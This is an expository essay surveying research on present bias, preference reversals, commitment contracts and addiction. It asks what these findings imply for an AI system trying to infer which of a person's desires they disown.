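Many experiments on discounting use money, because it is easy to measure and everyone wants it. But someone who takes $20 today doesn't have to spend it today, so her choice may be weak evidence of when she wants to enjoy what it buys. Choices about when to work are a better test, since people feel the effort when they do the work.

*Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) compared present bias in choices about effort and about money. Participants divided tedious computer tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates. They did this once in advance and again on the first of the two dates, when some of the work was imminent. They also divided sums of money between dates. The estimated β, which equals 1 when there is no present bias, was about 0.9 for effort and about 0.97 for money. People put off work more than their plans implied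 but were nearly consistent about money. Those with more present bias over effort were also more likely to accept a binding restriction on their later choices.

In a 2021 meta-analysis, Imai, Rutter and Camerer pooled 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used this method of dividing work or money between dates. On average people were present-biased, but estimates varied widely, depending mainly on whether the reward was money. The difference shrank once Imai and colleagues corrected for signs that researchers had been more likely to report results showing present bias.

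The canteen students also made choices about money, and their average β was 1.015, not significantly different from 1. Students who were inconsistent about food were no more likely than others to be inconsistent about money. With 73 students, Danzer and Zeidler could have missed a weak link, but their results give no reason to think a system could use someone's impatience with money to correct their lunch orders.

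Even the experiments on effort may understate present bias. Experimenters usually carry out only one of a participant's choices, picked at random, so participants don't know whether a choice will count when they make it. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was both immediate and certain, as it usually is with temptations outside the laboratory.

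### Why people change their choices

Suppose a woman orders a salad for next Thursday and on Thursday wants a burger. She may have learned something since ordering, such as that she'll be working until nine. Her tastes may have shifted because she had salad on Wednesday. Or she may have been unsure what she'd want when Thursday came, and picked the salad as the safest choice. In all these cases she may be happy to want the burger.

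Random changes in taste would not explain such consistent reversals, because they should cancel out, with as many people moving towards salad as away from it. *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with an experiment on thirsty people. When they could have juice immediately, 60% chose a small amount now over twice as much in five minutes. When both options were 20 minutes further away, only 30% chose the smaller amount.

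Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, showed that changes in taste need not cancel out. They built an example that roughly reproduces the Amsterdam results with people whose preferences are entirely time-consistent:

1. On the day, each person has an 80% chance of slightly preferring the unhealthy snack, by 1 unit. There is a 20% chance that they feel gorged and strongly prefer fruit, by 5 units.
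2. Someone who doesn't yet know which mood they will be in should plan on fruit, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so the unhealthy snack is worth slightly less on average.
3. Suppose 38% of people don't know their future mood and 62% do. All of the first group plan on fruit, as do a fifth of the second, which makes about 50% in total.
4. On the day, only the 20% who feel gorged take fruit. About 30% of people have switched to the unhealthy snack and nobody has switched the other way.

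Everyone in this example plans sensibly and then eats what they want, without giving in to temptation. A system that held them to their original choice would make everyone who switched worse off.

Strack and Taubinsky also proved that when there are two options, or several along a single scale with one favourite point, switching rules out time consistency only if people who preferred one option in advance always prefer the other on the day. In Amsterdam, even in the groups that switched most, 18% of those who had planned on fruit still took it. Strack and Taubinsky knew of no experiment of this type that had found a complete reversal.

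Estimates of β have the same problem. Strack and Taubinsky described a hypothetical effort experiment, loosely based on the one by Augenblick and colleagues, in which people plan to do 50% of the work on the first day but do 45% on average when the day comes. To estimate β from this, a researcher has to assume something about what people learned in between. If a hard day tends to be followed by an easier one, the data can imply a β of 0.15, which is extreme present bias. If it tends to be followed by an even harder one, the same data can imply 8.17, which would mean caring far more about the future than the present.

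Such changes in circumstances probably matter a lot in practice. If switching came from a stable trait, the same people would switch each time. Strack and Taubinsky calculate from the correlations reported by Sadoff and colleagues that stable differences between shoppers explain only 4% to 11% of the variation in how they changed their orders. In the effort experiment, the figure was at most 2%. We therefore learn very little about a particular shopper from seeing her change her order once.

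The Amsterdam office workers may still have been time-inconsistent. The snack example works only because the rare moods are intense and favour fruit, while the common ones are mild and favour chocolate. The same explanation would work for groceries and tedious work only if moods were also skewed in the right direction there. Present bias explains all three results with one assumption, and it is probably part of the truth. Without further assumptions, though, these experiments can't establish how large it is.

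Asking people what they would pay would help distinguish inconsistent preferences from changing moods. Suppose that a week ahead a man would pay $1 to get fruit instead of chocolate. On the day, he would pay $1 to get chocolate instead of fruit four times out of five, and $5 to get fruit instead of chocolate the rest of the time. On average, fruit is then worth 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20 more to him than chocolate. If his preferences were consistent, the average would still be $1, so changing moods can't explain the drop. This method works only if money is worth the same to him whatever his mood, which is plausible for small sums paid some time later. Strack and Taubinsky conclude in the 2026 version of their paper that experiments that simply let people revise a choice need stronger assumptions than researchers may have realised.

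Measuring time inconsistency better would still not show which desires are unwanted. The man who planned on fruit and took the chocolate might wish he didn't crave chocolate. He might instead think last week's plan was priggish, or have no opinion about the craving or the plan. Read and van Leeuwen report that many participants felt they ought to take the snack they had originally chosen, but this may have been politeness towards someone who had brought it specially. None of the experiments asked people whether they wanted to be rid of the desire that changed their choice. The change also doesn't settle the separate question of whether the plan or the later choice should have authority.

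People can also have an unwanted desire without ever changing a plan. A smoker who hates her craving but knows she won't beat it may put cigarettes on her shopping list every Sunday and buy them every Monday. Her choices are consistent, so a search for reversals would miss her. It would also pick up many people who planned to eat salad and changed their minds only because they had lost their taste for it.

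### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Using prices to measure preferences has a problem of its own, which two psychologists, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, demonstrated in 1971. They gave people pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a small win and the other a low chance of a large one, as in this example:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Average payoff |
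|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Lichtenstein and Slovic showed people pairs of bets, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot, and asked which one they would rather play. Later the same people saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. Someone who prefers the safe bet should price it higher, but many people chose the safe bet and then asked for more money for the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and pricing the safe bet higher, was much rarer. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

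This was awkward for economists, who generally assume that people have one set of preferences and that any sound method of asking will reveal it. In 1979 two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to eliminate the effect by designing experiments to rule out possible explanations for it. People might have been careless because nothing was at stake, so some participants played for real money. They might have been indifferent and picked at random, so participants could say they didn't care which bet they got. Or they might have asked for too much out of habit, as sellers do when they expect to haggle, so one version of the instructions avoided any mention of selling and asked what sum would be exactly as good as the bet.

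Paying people to take care did not reduce the reversals. When participants chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time if they were playing for nothing and 70% of the time if they were playing for real money. When those playing for money chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only about 13% of the time. Careless mistakes would not produce such a lopsided pattern.

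The usual explanation is that the form of the question changes what people attend to. Because a price is a sum of money, people asked for one start from the amount they could win, $16 in the example, and don't lower it enough to account for the poor odds. When they choose between two bets, they give more weight to the chance of winning. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that most of these reversals came from people setting too high a price on the long shot.

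The pricing method that Strack and Taubinsky recommend may avoid this problem, because it compares one price with another. If people overstate what they would pay by the same proportion a week ahead and on the day, the error cancels out. It would not cancel out if what someone said she would pay were compared with what she later chose.

Reversals between questions don't reveal unwanted desires, because people who choose the safe bet but ask for more money for the long shot don't disown either answer. A compulsive gambler might wish that long shots didn't excite him, but the evidence for that would be his saying so or trying to stay out of casinos. He might say the same even if his choices and prices agreed.

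A value-learning system trained only on choices would infer that a typical participant valued the safe bet more, and one trained only on prices would infer the opposite. More data of the same kind would make each system more confident without resolving the disagreement. The two questionnaires that DeMarree and colleagues gave the same students about their ideal attitudes also gave conflicting results, so asking directly about second-order desires doesn't avoid the problem. Asking in several ways would at least show where the answers depend on the question, but not which answer to believe.

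## Paying to restrict one's own future choices

A smoker who says she wants to quit may only be giving the respectable answer. Her wish is easier to believe if she gives a bank $50 that she will lose if she fails a nicotine test in six months, because insincerity could cost her money. Economists call this a commitment device, a restriction or penalty that a person places on her own future choices solely to influence them. Phone time limits and the instructions that some psychiatric patients leave for their own future treatment work in a similar way.

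Commitment devices look like better evidence for premise 2 than changed plans do. Someone who pays to stop herself from dropping a plan apparently favors the plan over the desire that threatens it, whereas dropping a plan may just reflect a different mood.

### From a locked account to an unwanted desire

The inference has four steps:

1. An extra option can't harm someone who expects to choose as she now wants to, because she can ignore it.
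2. She would therefore never pay to remove an option, or accept a penalty for taking it.
3. So anyone who does pay expects to choose something she doesn't now want to choose.
4. The desire that would make her choose it is one she disowns.

The first three steps follow from the standard economic model of choice, in which a commitment device is useful only to people who are time-inconsistent and at least partly aware of it.

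Step 3 has exceptions. A woman may lock up her savings to keep them from her husband, or from a cousin who is always short of money. She may also sign because the bank's representative is standing at her door, or because she has misjudged what the contract will cost her.

Step 4 fails for Frankfurt's doctor, who would pay to be kept from the drug and pay to crave it too.

### Savings, cigarettes and sobriety

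*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2021) lists 33 studies in which researchers offered people commitment devices at no charge. On average, 37% of people accepted contracts that carried a penalty and 45% accepted ones that removed an option. Only 22% accepted penalties when their own money was at stake, compared with 47% when the researchers had supplied the money.

In one of the best-known trials, described in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered 710 clients of a rural bank in the Philippines an account that barred withdrawals until a date or balance the client had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so clients gained no financial reward for accepting the restriction. Even so, 202 of them (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among everyone assigned to receive the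 offer than in a control group. This difference equaled 81% of what clients had held at the start.

Before offering the account, Ashraf and colleagues asked clients whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or a larger sum in a month, then asked the same question about six and seven months ahead. Women who were impatient only about the present were more likely to open the account, which fits the inference. The link was not significant for men, and similar questions about rice and ice cream did not predict who would open an account. Nearly half of those who opened one were saving for Christmas, a birthday or another celebration. Some may have wanted protection from their own impulses, and others from relatives with a claim on the money.

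A later trial at the same bank is more relevant to unwanted desires, because relatives have no claim on a smoker's cigarettes. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) had the bank's staff approach smokers in the street and offer 781 of them a savings account. Clients could deposit money for six months but not withdraw it. They then took a urine test for traces of nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. The average client deposited about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

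Only 83 of the 781 smokers (11%) signed the contract. Before the offer, 73% had said that they wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives, and 18% that they wanted to stop now. The shares that Giné and colleagues report imply that about one in eight of those who wanted to stop at some point signed, and fewer than one in five of those who wanted to stop now. Declining the contract is therefore poor evidence that someone is content to smoke. Conversely, about 12 of the 83 who signed hadn't said that they ever wanted to stop. Smokers who said they were so addicted that they needed help were no more likely to sign than the rest.

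Two-thirds of those who signed failed the test and lost their deposits. Even so, at a surprise test after a year, when nobody had money at stake, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, whose pass rate was between 9% and 15%. The range depends on what one assumes about people who refused the test or whom the staff couldn't find.

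It isn't clear that the contract itself caused this. In the trial's largest wave, 18% of those who signed passed the test at 12 months, compared with 11% of those who declined and 8.5% of the control group, counting everyone who missed the test as a smoker. Because so few people signed, about two-thirds of the difference between the smokers who were offered the contract and the control group came from people who had turned it down. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract may have prompted some people to try to quit. The difference could also be due to chance, since it was at best marginally significant in that wave.

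In other trials, more people accepted such restrictions. The economist Frank Schilbach offered rickshaw drivers in Chennai a choice between a sum of money for certain and the same sum only if they stayed sober. Carrera and colleagues report that between 31% and 55% chose the conditional payment. In *Healthier by Precommitment* (2014), households that already received 25% off healthy groceries could put that discount at risk for six months. They would lose it for any month in which they failed to raise the healthy share of their shopping by five percentage points. Of the households offered this, 36% agreed, and they raised the share by 3.5 points on average.

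Economists have often taken results like these as proof that many people know they have self-control problems. According to Carrera and colleagues, only 17 of the 33 studies mention other explanations, such as confusion or a wish to please the experimenter.

### A gym that offered contracts both ways

Carrera and colleagues tested the inference by offering people contracts that hardly anyone should want. They asked 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest to choose between an unconditional $80 and $80 only if they came to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option never pays more than the first, so the only reason to prefer it is that the threat of losing $80 might get you to the gym.

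The members also chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came 11 times or fewer. In the first two rounds of the study, 849 of them answered the same pair of questions about 8 visits and 16 visits. A random draw decided which answer would count. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the shares Carrera and colleagues report.

| Threshold | Took contract to go at least this often | Took contract to go less often | Took both | Would have taken both if the choices were unrelated |
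|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 21% | 15% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 14% | 9% |

Demand for the ordinary contracts was high, and if Carrera and colleagues had offered only those, their results would have looked like further support for the inference. But about a third of members also took contracts that would punish them for exercising. Someone might want such a contract if, for example, they were injured and couldn't keep away from the gym. It is much harder to explain why anyone would take both contracts at the same threshold, as 21% of members did at 12 visits. Members who took one kind were also more likely than others to take the other kind. If the ordinary contracts reflected a settled wish to exercise more, the people who took them should have been less likely to take the contracts that punished exercise.

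Misreading or random clicking doesn't seem to explain this. Members who expected to make many visits thought they were more likely to meet the target for more visits and less likely to meet the target for fewer, so they could tell the two apart. Only 3.5% failed an attention check, and excluding everyone who failed this or similar checks lowered demand for the contracts to go less from 31% to 30%. Members who expected to visit well above the limit took these contracts nearly as often as everyone else, so the demand didn't come only from people who were sure to fulfil the contract anyway and would lose no money by taking it.

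Carrera and colleagues conclude that many people make mistakes when they value a contract, or tend to say yes to what someone offers them. These mistakes don't cancel out when the answer is yes or no. Suppose only 5% of people want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong option. Of every 1,000 people, 45 of the 50 who want the contract take it, and so do 95 of the 950 who don't want it. That makes 140 people who sign, nearly three times the number who want to, and about two-thirds of them sign by mistake. The people most prone to error will tend to sign both kinds of contract, which would produce the correlation in the gym.

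Counting only people who took the contract to go more and refused the one to go less does not seem to solve this problem. Slightly more than half of those who took the contract to go more meet this condition. Carrera and colleagues found that, by their separate measure, these people did not value changing their behaviour more than anyone else did.

### The behaviour change premium

That measure depends on a prediction about what a small incentive is worth. Suppose a woman expects to go to the gym eight times next month, and someone offers her $1 per visit. She should value the offer at about $8, the amount she expects to earn. The dollar might lead her to make an extra visit, but if she is time-consistent, that visit adds almost nothing to the offer's value. She was already making every visit she thought worthwhile, so she must have been nearly indifferent about any visit that a dollar could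 add.

If she would pay $10 for the offer, the extra $2 needs another explanation. She may think she ought to go more often than she will, and value the dollar for pushing her. That $2 is her behaviour change premium. With larger incentives, her expected visits rise noticeably, so the calculation uses the average of the visits she expects with and without the increase:

premium = (what she would pay for the increase) − (size of the increase) × (average expected visits)

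Carrera and colleagues asked gym members to forecast their visits at seven rates of pay, from nothing to $12 per visit, and to state the most money they would give up to receive each rate. At $1 per visit, members expected on average to come 12.9 times and so earn about $12.90, but they would have given up $18.30 for the incentive.

Some of that excess may come from people liking any bonus on offer. Carrera and colleagues therefore prefer to leave out the first dollar and count only increases from one positive rate to another. By this stricter method, the average premium was $1.20 for each dollar added to the rate. Members expected each added dollar to add about two-thirds of a visit, so getting themselves to the gym one more time was worth $1.78 to them.

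People may state these prices as carelessly as they choose contracts, but members can overvalue an incentive as well as undervalue it, so the errors should cancel out over a large group. The average premium also varied as a measure of self-awareness should. It was larger among people whose goals were well above what they expected to do, and close to zero among those who expected the incentive not to change their visits.

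The measure is much less useful for individuals. A third of the individual estimates were negative, which taken literally would mean that those people wanted to exercise less. Carrera and colleagues attribute this to error. The method can establish that a group of people wishes to act differently, but an AI system serving one gym member needs evidence of whether she does.

Whether members took a contract was barely related to the size of their premium. Members whose premium was one standard deviation higher were only about three percentage points more likely to take a contract to exercise more. Knowing that a member had signed such a contract would have given a system almost no information about how much she valued changing her behaviour.

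### Better self-knowledge, less demand

If people sign contracts because they know their own weaknesses, making them more aware of those weaknesses should increase demand. Carrera and colleagues also tested this. In the second and third rounds of the study, they showed a random half of the members a graph of their visits over the past 20 weeks, asked them to estimate their weekly average, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their visits by about one a week. The members made a similar error, since without any incentive they forecast 11.5 visits in four weeks and made 7.2.

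This information about themselves made members less optimistic. It also raised the average premium they placed on changing their behaviour by $1.36, compared with $0.66 in the group that received no information, and reduced their demand for contracts to exercise more by eight percentage points.

The reason is that a contract is risky for someone who might not fulfil it. Suppose the woman in the earlier workout example knows that her β is 0.5, and count each unit of discomfort (6) or benefit (10) as a dollar. A contract that costs her $80 if she stays at home on Tuesday would get her to the gym whenever she is able to go, and on Monday she values going at $4. But one time in five she will be ill or stuck at work, and will lose the $80. On average the contract is worth 0.8 × $4 − 0.2 × $80 = −$12.80 to her, so she should refuse it. An overconfident friend who thinks she will never miss a workout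 sees no risk in the contract, and so no reason to refuse it.

A smaller penalty would suit her better. The threat of losing $3 tomorrow would get her to the gym, because −6 + 0.5 × (10 + 3) = 0.5, and the chance that she can't go would cost her only 60 cents on average. That contract is worth $2.60 to her. Whether she signs depends on the size of the penalty and the risk of illness as well as how much she wants to change.

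Carrera and colleagues show that when the burden of going to the gym varies widely from day to day, even moderate uncertainty means that no penalty is worth accepting for most people. In one of their examples, the burden is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range, and it outweighs the benefit of the visit a fifth of the time. In that case, nobody who believes their β is 0.8 or higher should accept any penalty. They estimate that the gym members' β was about 0.55 on average, but that members believed it was 0.84. By this reasoning many of the members should have refused, yet about half took the contract for 12 visits. Those who most overestimated their future visits were the most likely to sign.

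### Who signs and who defaults

The same pattern appears in other trials. In a 2018 draft of their paper, Sadoff and colleagues report that about half of the grocery shoppers they studied agreed to fix their orders in advance, and that shoppers who had made swaps were less likely to agree. They point out that if the people with the worst self-control problems are also the least aware of them, the offer will mostly attract people it can do little to help.

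In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), the economist Anett John offered people in the Philippines a savings plan with regular instalments, in which savers set their own penalty for missing a payment. About 27% accepted, and 55% of those defaulted. People whose answers suggested they were present-biased and well aware of it were less likely to sign up or to default. John argues that people who are only partly aware of their present bias choose penalties too weak to keep them saving, and end up paying them, while fully aware people are more cautious about signing up and better at setting penalties that work.

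Some people also worry about paying a penalty by accident. Afzal, d'Adda and colleagues (2024), in *Demand for Commitment in Credit and Saving Contracts*, offered loans and savings plans to nearly 3,200 current and former clients of a Pakistani lender, adding penalties and reminders to some at random. Clients valued the fixed schedule of instalments, and some took savings plans that paid back less than they had put in. But on average they showed no demand for a penalty for missing an instalment, and adding one to a loan made them less likely to take it. Clients with poor financial discipline did value penalties on savings plans that came with reminders. Afzal and colleagues suggest that these clients saw that a penalty would help them but feared incurring it if they forgot a payment.

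A system that treated commitment as a sign of an unwanted desire would thus wrongly infer that some people have one, when they committed only because they say yes to most things. It would also overlook people who have an unwanted desire but don't commit, either because they know their weaknesses well enough to expect to fail or because they naively think they don't need help.

### Committing to the unhealthy snack

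People sometimes commit themselves to what looks like the temptation. In *When choice matters*, Favara, Mihaylova and Sánchez (2026) asked participants in a long-running study in Peru which snack, from a set of healthy and unhealthy ones, they would prefer after a blood test the next day. Participants also said whether they wanted to fix that choice or decide on the spot, and 68.5% wanted to fix it. Explaining the purpose of precommitment to some of them first made no significant difference.

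The researchers then overrode the decisions of a randomly chosen group, so people who had wanted to fix their snack had to choose on the day. Those who had tried to commit to a healthy snack became less likely to eat one, as we would expect if the commitment had been protecting them from temptation. But those who had tried to commit to an unhealthy snack became more likely to eat a healthy one.

Some of this is bound to happen whenever people choose twice. A woman who has picked an apple can only change to something less healthy, and a man who has picked crisps can only change to something healthier. Fixing a choice prevents either change, and people may want to fix it only to have the matter settled. Favara and colleagues conclude that commitment devices need careful targeting, because enforcing them can also keep people from healthy choices. A system that enforces the man's request for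 crisps holds him to something he might have passed up on the day. If it enforces only requests for apples, it is acting on its own view of what people should eat.

Favara and colleagues charged nothing for fixing a choice, which may partly explain why so many people wanted to do so. Carrera and colleagues note that in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment on tedious computer work, 59% of participants accepted a restriction on their later choices, although only 33% showed present bias. They also note that demand dropped substantially once the restriction had even a small price. Demand appears to have fallen less among the Chennai drivers. A system should give more weight to a commitment that someone paid for than to one they accepted for free.

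Researchers do not yet know how stable any of these preferences are. In *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, Suchy and Toussaert (2024) planned to have about 200 people evaluate seven menus of different lengths on a food-ordering platform. Participants would rank the menus, put a price on each, choose between pairs, and then repeat all three tasks. Someone who wants to avoid temptation should prefer the shorter menu in all three tasks, both times. The researchers ran the study in November 2024, but its trial registry entry listed no results when they last updated it in August 2025.

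### What the contracts still show

Commitment contracts can still work. In the third round of the gym study, Carrera and colleagues randomly gave some members the contract for 12 visits. Those who had wanted it made 3.5 more visits in four weeks than they would have without it, a large increase for people who averaged about seven.

But the contract had just as large an effect on members who had turned it down. They made four more visits. An $80 penalty changes people's behaviour whether or not they asked for it, so the change is no evidence that they wanted to change. A system that judged its interventions by whether behaviour improved would count both groups as successes.

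The contract also did not clearly benefit those who chose it. More than a third missed the target and lost the money. Carrera and colleagues estimate that taking the contract left people worse off by $18.69 on average, after counting the health benefits of exercise, the effort it took and the lost payments. They also calculate that paying every member $1.90 per visit would have increased attendance as much as the contract did, with a larger gain for society. These estimates depend on judging people's welfare by their long-run preferences, which is common in economics but disputed.

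Other evidence supports the inference better than the first choices of gym members do. Carrera and colleagues cite a study of data-entry workers in which those who showed signs of time inconsistency were more likely to take up contracts, but only after they had tried the contracts several times. People may need experience to learn how a contract will affect them, and if so, a decision to renew one is more informative than a decision to sign a first one. The stakes in that study, and in the trials on savings and sobriety, were also larger than $80, and people may take more care when they have more to lose.

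A small laboratory study also suggests that people can use commitment skilfully. Forbes, Raio and Kalenscher (2026), in *Precommitment promotes healthier food choices under stress*, had 29 people who generally tried to eat healthily make food choices once under stress and once without it. The more stressed they felt, the more they were inclined to choose tastier and less healthy food. Stress also led them to restrict their options more, which counteracted this inclination. With so few participants, this is only suggestive, but people would behave this way if they could feel a temptation growing and wanted to avoid giving in to it.

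The behaviour change premium remains the firmest result. Even gym members who received no information about themselves put a positive value on going to the gym more often than they expected to. As a group they wished to act differently, and errors that average out across members can't explain this. The result supports the part of premise 1 about behaviour.

### Stopping the act and losing the desire

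The premium measures how much people want to exercise more. A member who would pay $1.78 for an extra visit may love spending evenings on the sofa and not want to stop enjoying them.

The smoking contract also targets smoking rather than the craving for it. The urine test detects nicotine, so a man who craves cigarettes all day but doesn't smoke gets his money back, as does a man who has stopped craving them. If the contract did help some people stay off cigarettes for six months after it ended, their cravings may have faded, or they may have become better at living with them. The trial doesn't show which, because it measured only whether they had been smoking.

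Products that reduce cravings are more promising evidence. Giné and colleagues cite a 2001 survey in which 17% of American smokers had used nicotine patches, gum or similar medication in the past year. Someone who buys patches has paid to weaken her cravings, but perhaps only because that makes it easier to stop smoking. Frankfurt's doctor would pay for a lock on the medicine cabinet but refuse a treatment that weakened his craving. Many smokers would presumably accept both kinds of help, so we couldn't tell from their choices whether they objected to the craving or only to smoking.

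Researchers could separate the two by making the offer to people who have already stopped. Consider a woman who has not smoked for three years, is confident she never will again, and still wants a cigarette every time she has a drink. A lock on her future choices would be worth nothing to her. If she would pay $100 for a pill that ended the craving and changed nothing else, she would be paying to be rid of the desire.

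## Craving and ambivalence in addiction

A craving can outlast a habit, as when a woman still wants a cigarette with every drink three years after she last smoked. Addiction researchers have a theory of how this can happen, but they disagree about how many people with addictions resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who hates his craving and acts on it anyway. The answer matters for premise 3 because the unwilling addict's wish to be rid of his craving is clearly his own, while someone who uses drugs gladly may have no such wish.

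### Wanting without liking

For much of the twentieth century, the usual explanation of addiction was that people first take drugs for pleasure and later to avoid withdrawal. This doesn't explain why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the evidence for an alternative they proposed in 1993. They distinguish liking something, which means getting pleasure from it, from "wanting" it. They put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean a pull that needs no thought and may be unconscious, and their technical name for this pull is incentive salience.

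The idea came from experiments on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. In the 1980s, most scientists believed it produced pleasure. Berridge and others destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. The rats no longer ate or drank on their own, but they licked their lips as much as ever when the researchers put sugar solution into their mouths, which showed that they still liked sugar even though they no longer "wanted" it.

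On this theory, addiction develops as follows:

1. A drug raises dopamine levels directly, by more than the pleasure it gives would.
2. The extra dopamine makes the drug, and whatever the person associates with it, such as a lighter or a bar, attract attention and seem worth pursuing.
3. Repeated use with breaks in between makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive, a change called sensitization. It can last for years after they stop.
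4. When they meet one of these cues, or vividly imagine the drug, dopamine surges and they feel an urge to take it. Stress can make the urge stronger.
5. The pleasure doesn't grow along with the urge, because dopamine doesn't produce the pleasure.

Craving comes in bursts and depends on the setting. Robinson and Berridge mention that flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over and they can soon smoke.

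Dill and Holton (2014), in *The Addict in Us all*, explain why changing one's mind doesn't remove a craving. Someone who wants a new gadget and then reads that it is badly made will usually stop wanting it without a struggle, because her desire depended on her reasons. A desire that comes from incentive salience doesn't depend on reasons in this way, so a drinker can be certain that alcohol is ruining his life and still feel an urge to drink when he passes the bar. Dill and Holton think that everyone has desires like this. People often want another crisp when they know they won't enjoy it, and on this view an addict's craving differs mainly in how it arose and how strong it is.

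### Evidence in people

Some of the best human evidence comes from Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine. Robinson and Berridge report that patients who were apathetic about food and other rewards still rated milkshakes as highly as healthy people did. Up to 45% of patients who take Parkinson's drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors develop strong new urges, such as to gamble, shop or binge on food. Other patients crave their dopamine medication and take far more than prescribed, although they don't necessarily like it any more than other patients do.

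In a study that followed heavy drinkers for ten years, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. In an experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too small for them to feel, and they pressed the cocaine button more while insisting that both buttons gave a placebo and that they were pressing them equally.

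The evidence is more mixed outside drug use. *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* found that people with compulsive sexual behaviour wanted sexual material more than others did without liking it more. But as the material became more explicit, wanting and liking rose together in both groups. For drug use, *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* (2026) accepts that sensitization is part of the explanation but argues that the theory neglects what happens when people are frustrated while seeking a drug.

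Even if the theory is right, liking something is different from valuing it. The drinkers in the ten-year study had come to want alcohol more and enjoyed it as much as ever, and some may have been content with that. The cocaine users could hardly have rejected a preference they didn't know they had. A man who starts gambling only after his doctor changes his medication has a better reason than most to think the urge isn't really his, but measuring how much he wants and likes gambling doesn't show whether he rejects the urge.

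### Conflict now or conflict later

Suppose a man decides at noon not to drink tonight, but at eight he pours a whisky. Henden divides philosophers' explanations of such cases into two groups. On synchronic accounts, at eight the man wants to stay sober but drinks anyway. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is the classic example. On diachronic accounts, his judgement shifts. He thinks at noon that it is best not to drink, at eight that a drink is fine, and the next morning that drinking was a mistake.

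*The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* summarises Heather and Segal's account of relapse, which belongs to the first group. On this account, a smoker concludes that she has better reason not to smoke, even after considering the immediate enjoyment a cigarette would bring, and she smokes anyway.

The philosopher Neil Levy defends a shifting-judgement account. He combines hyperbolic discounting, which can undo a plan, with Richard Holton's idea that temptation can change what people judge best. An addict therefore does what he wants at the moment of use. Levy thinks the addict's autonomy is still impaired, because he can't carry out the plans that reflect what he values over time. Matthews and Kennett add that after years of failed attempts, many people stop trusting themselves to carry out such plans. They may still value a sober life but think it is no longer open to them,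 so they give up.

The two accounts have different consequences for a system that asks people about their desires. If the first is true of the whisky drinker, he would say at any hour that he wished he didn't want to drink. If the second is true, he would sincerely say at eight in the evening that he was happy to want a drink. A system that asked him only in the evening would then find no unwanted desire, and one that asked only in the morning would miss that he sometimes approves of the desire.

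### What users say and what researchers measure

In interviews, people with addictions often describe conflict at the moment of use. For *Metaphor as a cognitive and relational tool for self-narrating experience of addiction*, Altavilla, Mazzaggio and colleagues (2025) interviewed 63 patients at public clinics in Italy, most of whom had problems with heroin, several drugs at once, or gambling. They also review earlier studies in which people described a divided self that both wants the drug and resists it, or called addiction a demon or a beast.

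It is hard to know how literally to take this language. Altavilla and colleagues note that blaming a demon can relieve guilt. Some patients may also have learned to talk this way from groups such as Alcoholics Anonymous, which teach that members are powerless over their addiction. In one of the earlier studies, by contrast, people on methadone, a heroin substitute, spoke of drug use as something they chose, and some described the treatment as "liquid handcuffs".

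In *From concepts to treatment* (Vandaele and Daeppen, 2022), Daeppen, who runs an addiction clinic in Lausanne, quotes a patient who likes drinking, thinks he should stop, and feels stuck. In Daeppen's experience, such ambivalence swings quickly within a day. Patients typically decide to seek treatment when suffering from withdrawal and decide to use when craving. This complicates premise 3, because a wish to quit, or to stop wanting to drink, may be as temporary as the craving if it comes from feeling ill.

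Researchers used to ask only how strongly someone wanted a drink. *Approaching Avoidance* proposes measuring the desire to drink and the desire not to drink separately, so that questionnaires can detect conflict between them. Someone who scores high on both is ambivalent, and someone who scores low on both is indifferent. *Changes in the Relative Balance of Approach and Avoidance Inclinations* distinguishes ambivalent drinkers from determined ones, who want to drink and have little wish not to. The older questionnaires could give an ambivalent drinker and a determined one the same craving score.

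These scales can therefore show that two motives are present at once, as a synchronic account requires. But someone can want not to drink without rejecting the desire to drink. *Priming of conflicting motivational orientations in heavy drinkers* gives the example of wanting a clear head the next day.

Other data fit a diachronic account. *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving* had patients on methadone bid for items related to drugs to varying degrees. They generally bid less for items they associated more strongly with drugs, as one might expect of people who want treatment, but this reluctance weakened when their craving rose. Craving may have changed what patients thought an item was worth, or it may have raised their bids without changing their judgement. The bids alone can't distinguish these explanations, and each is probably true of some people at some times.

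### What calm and craving people get wrong

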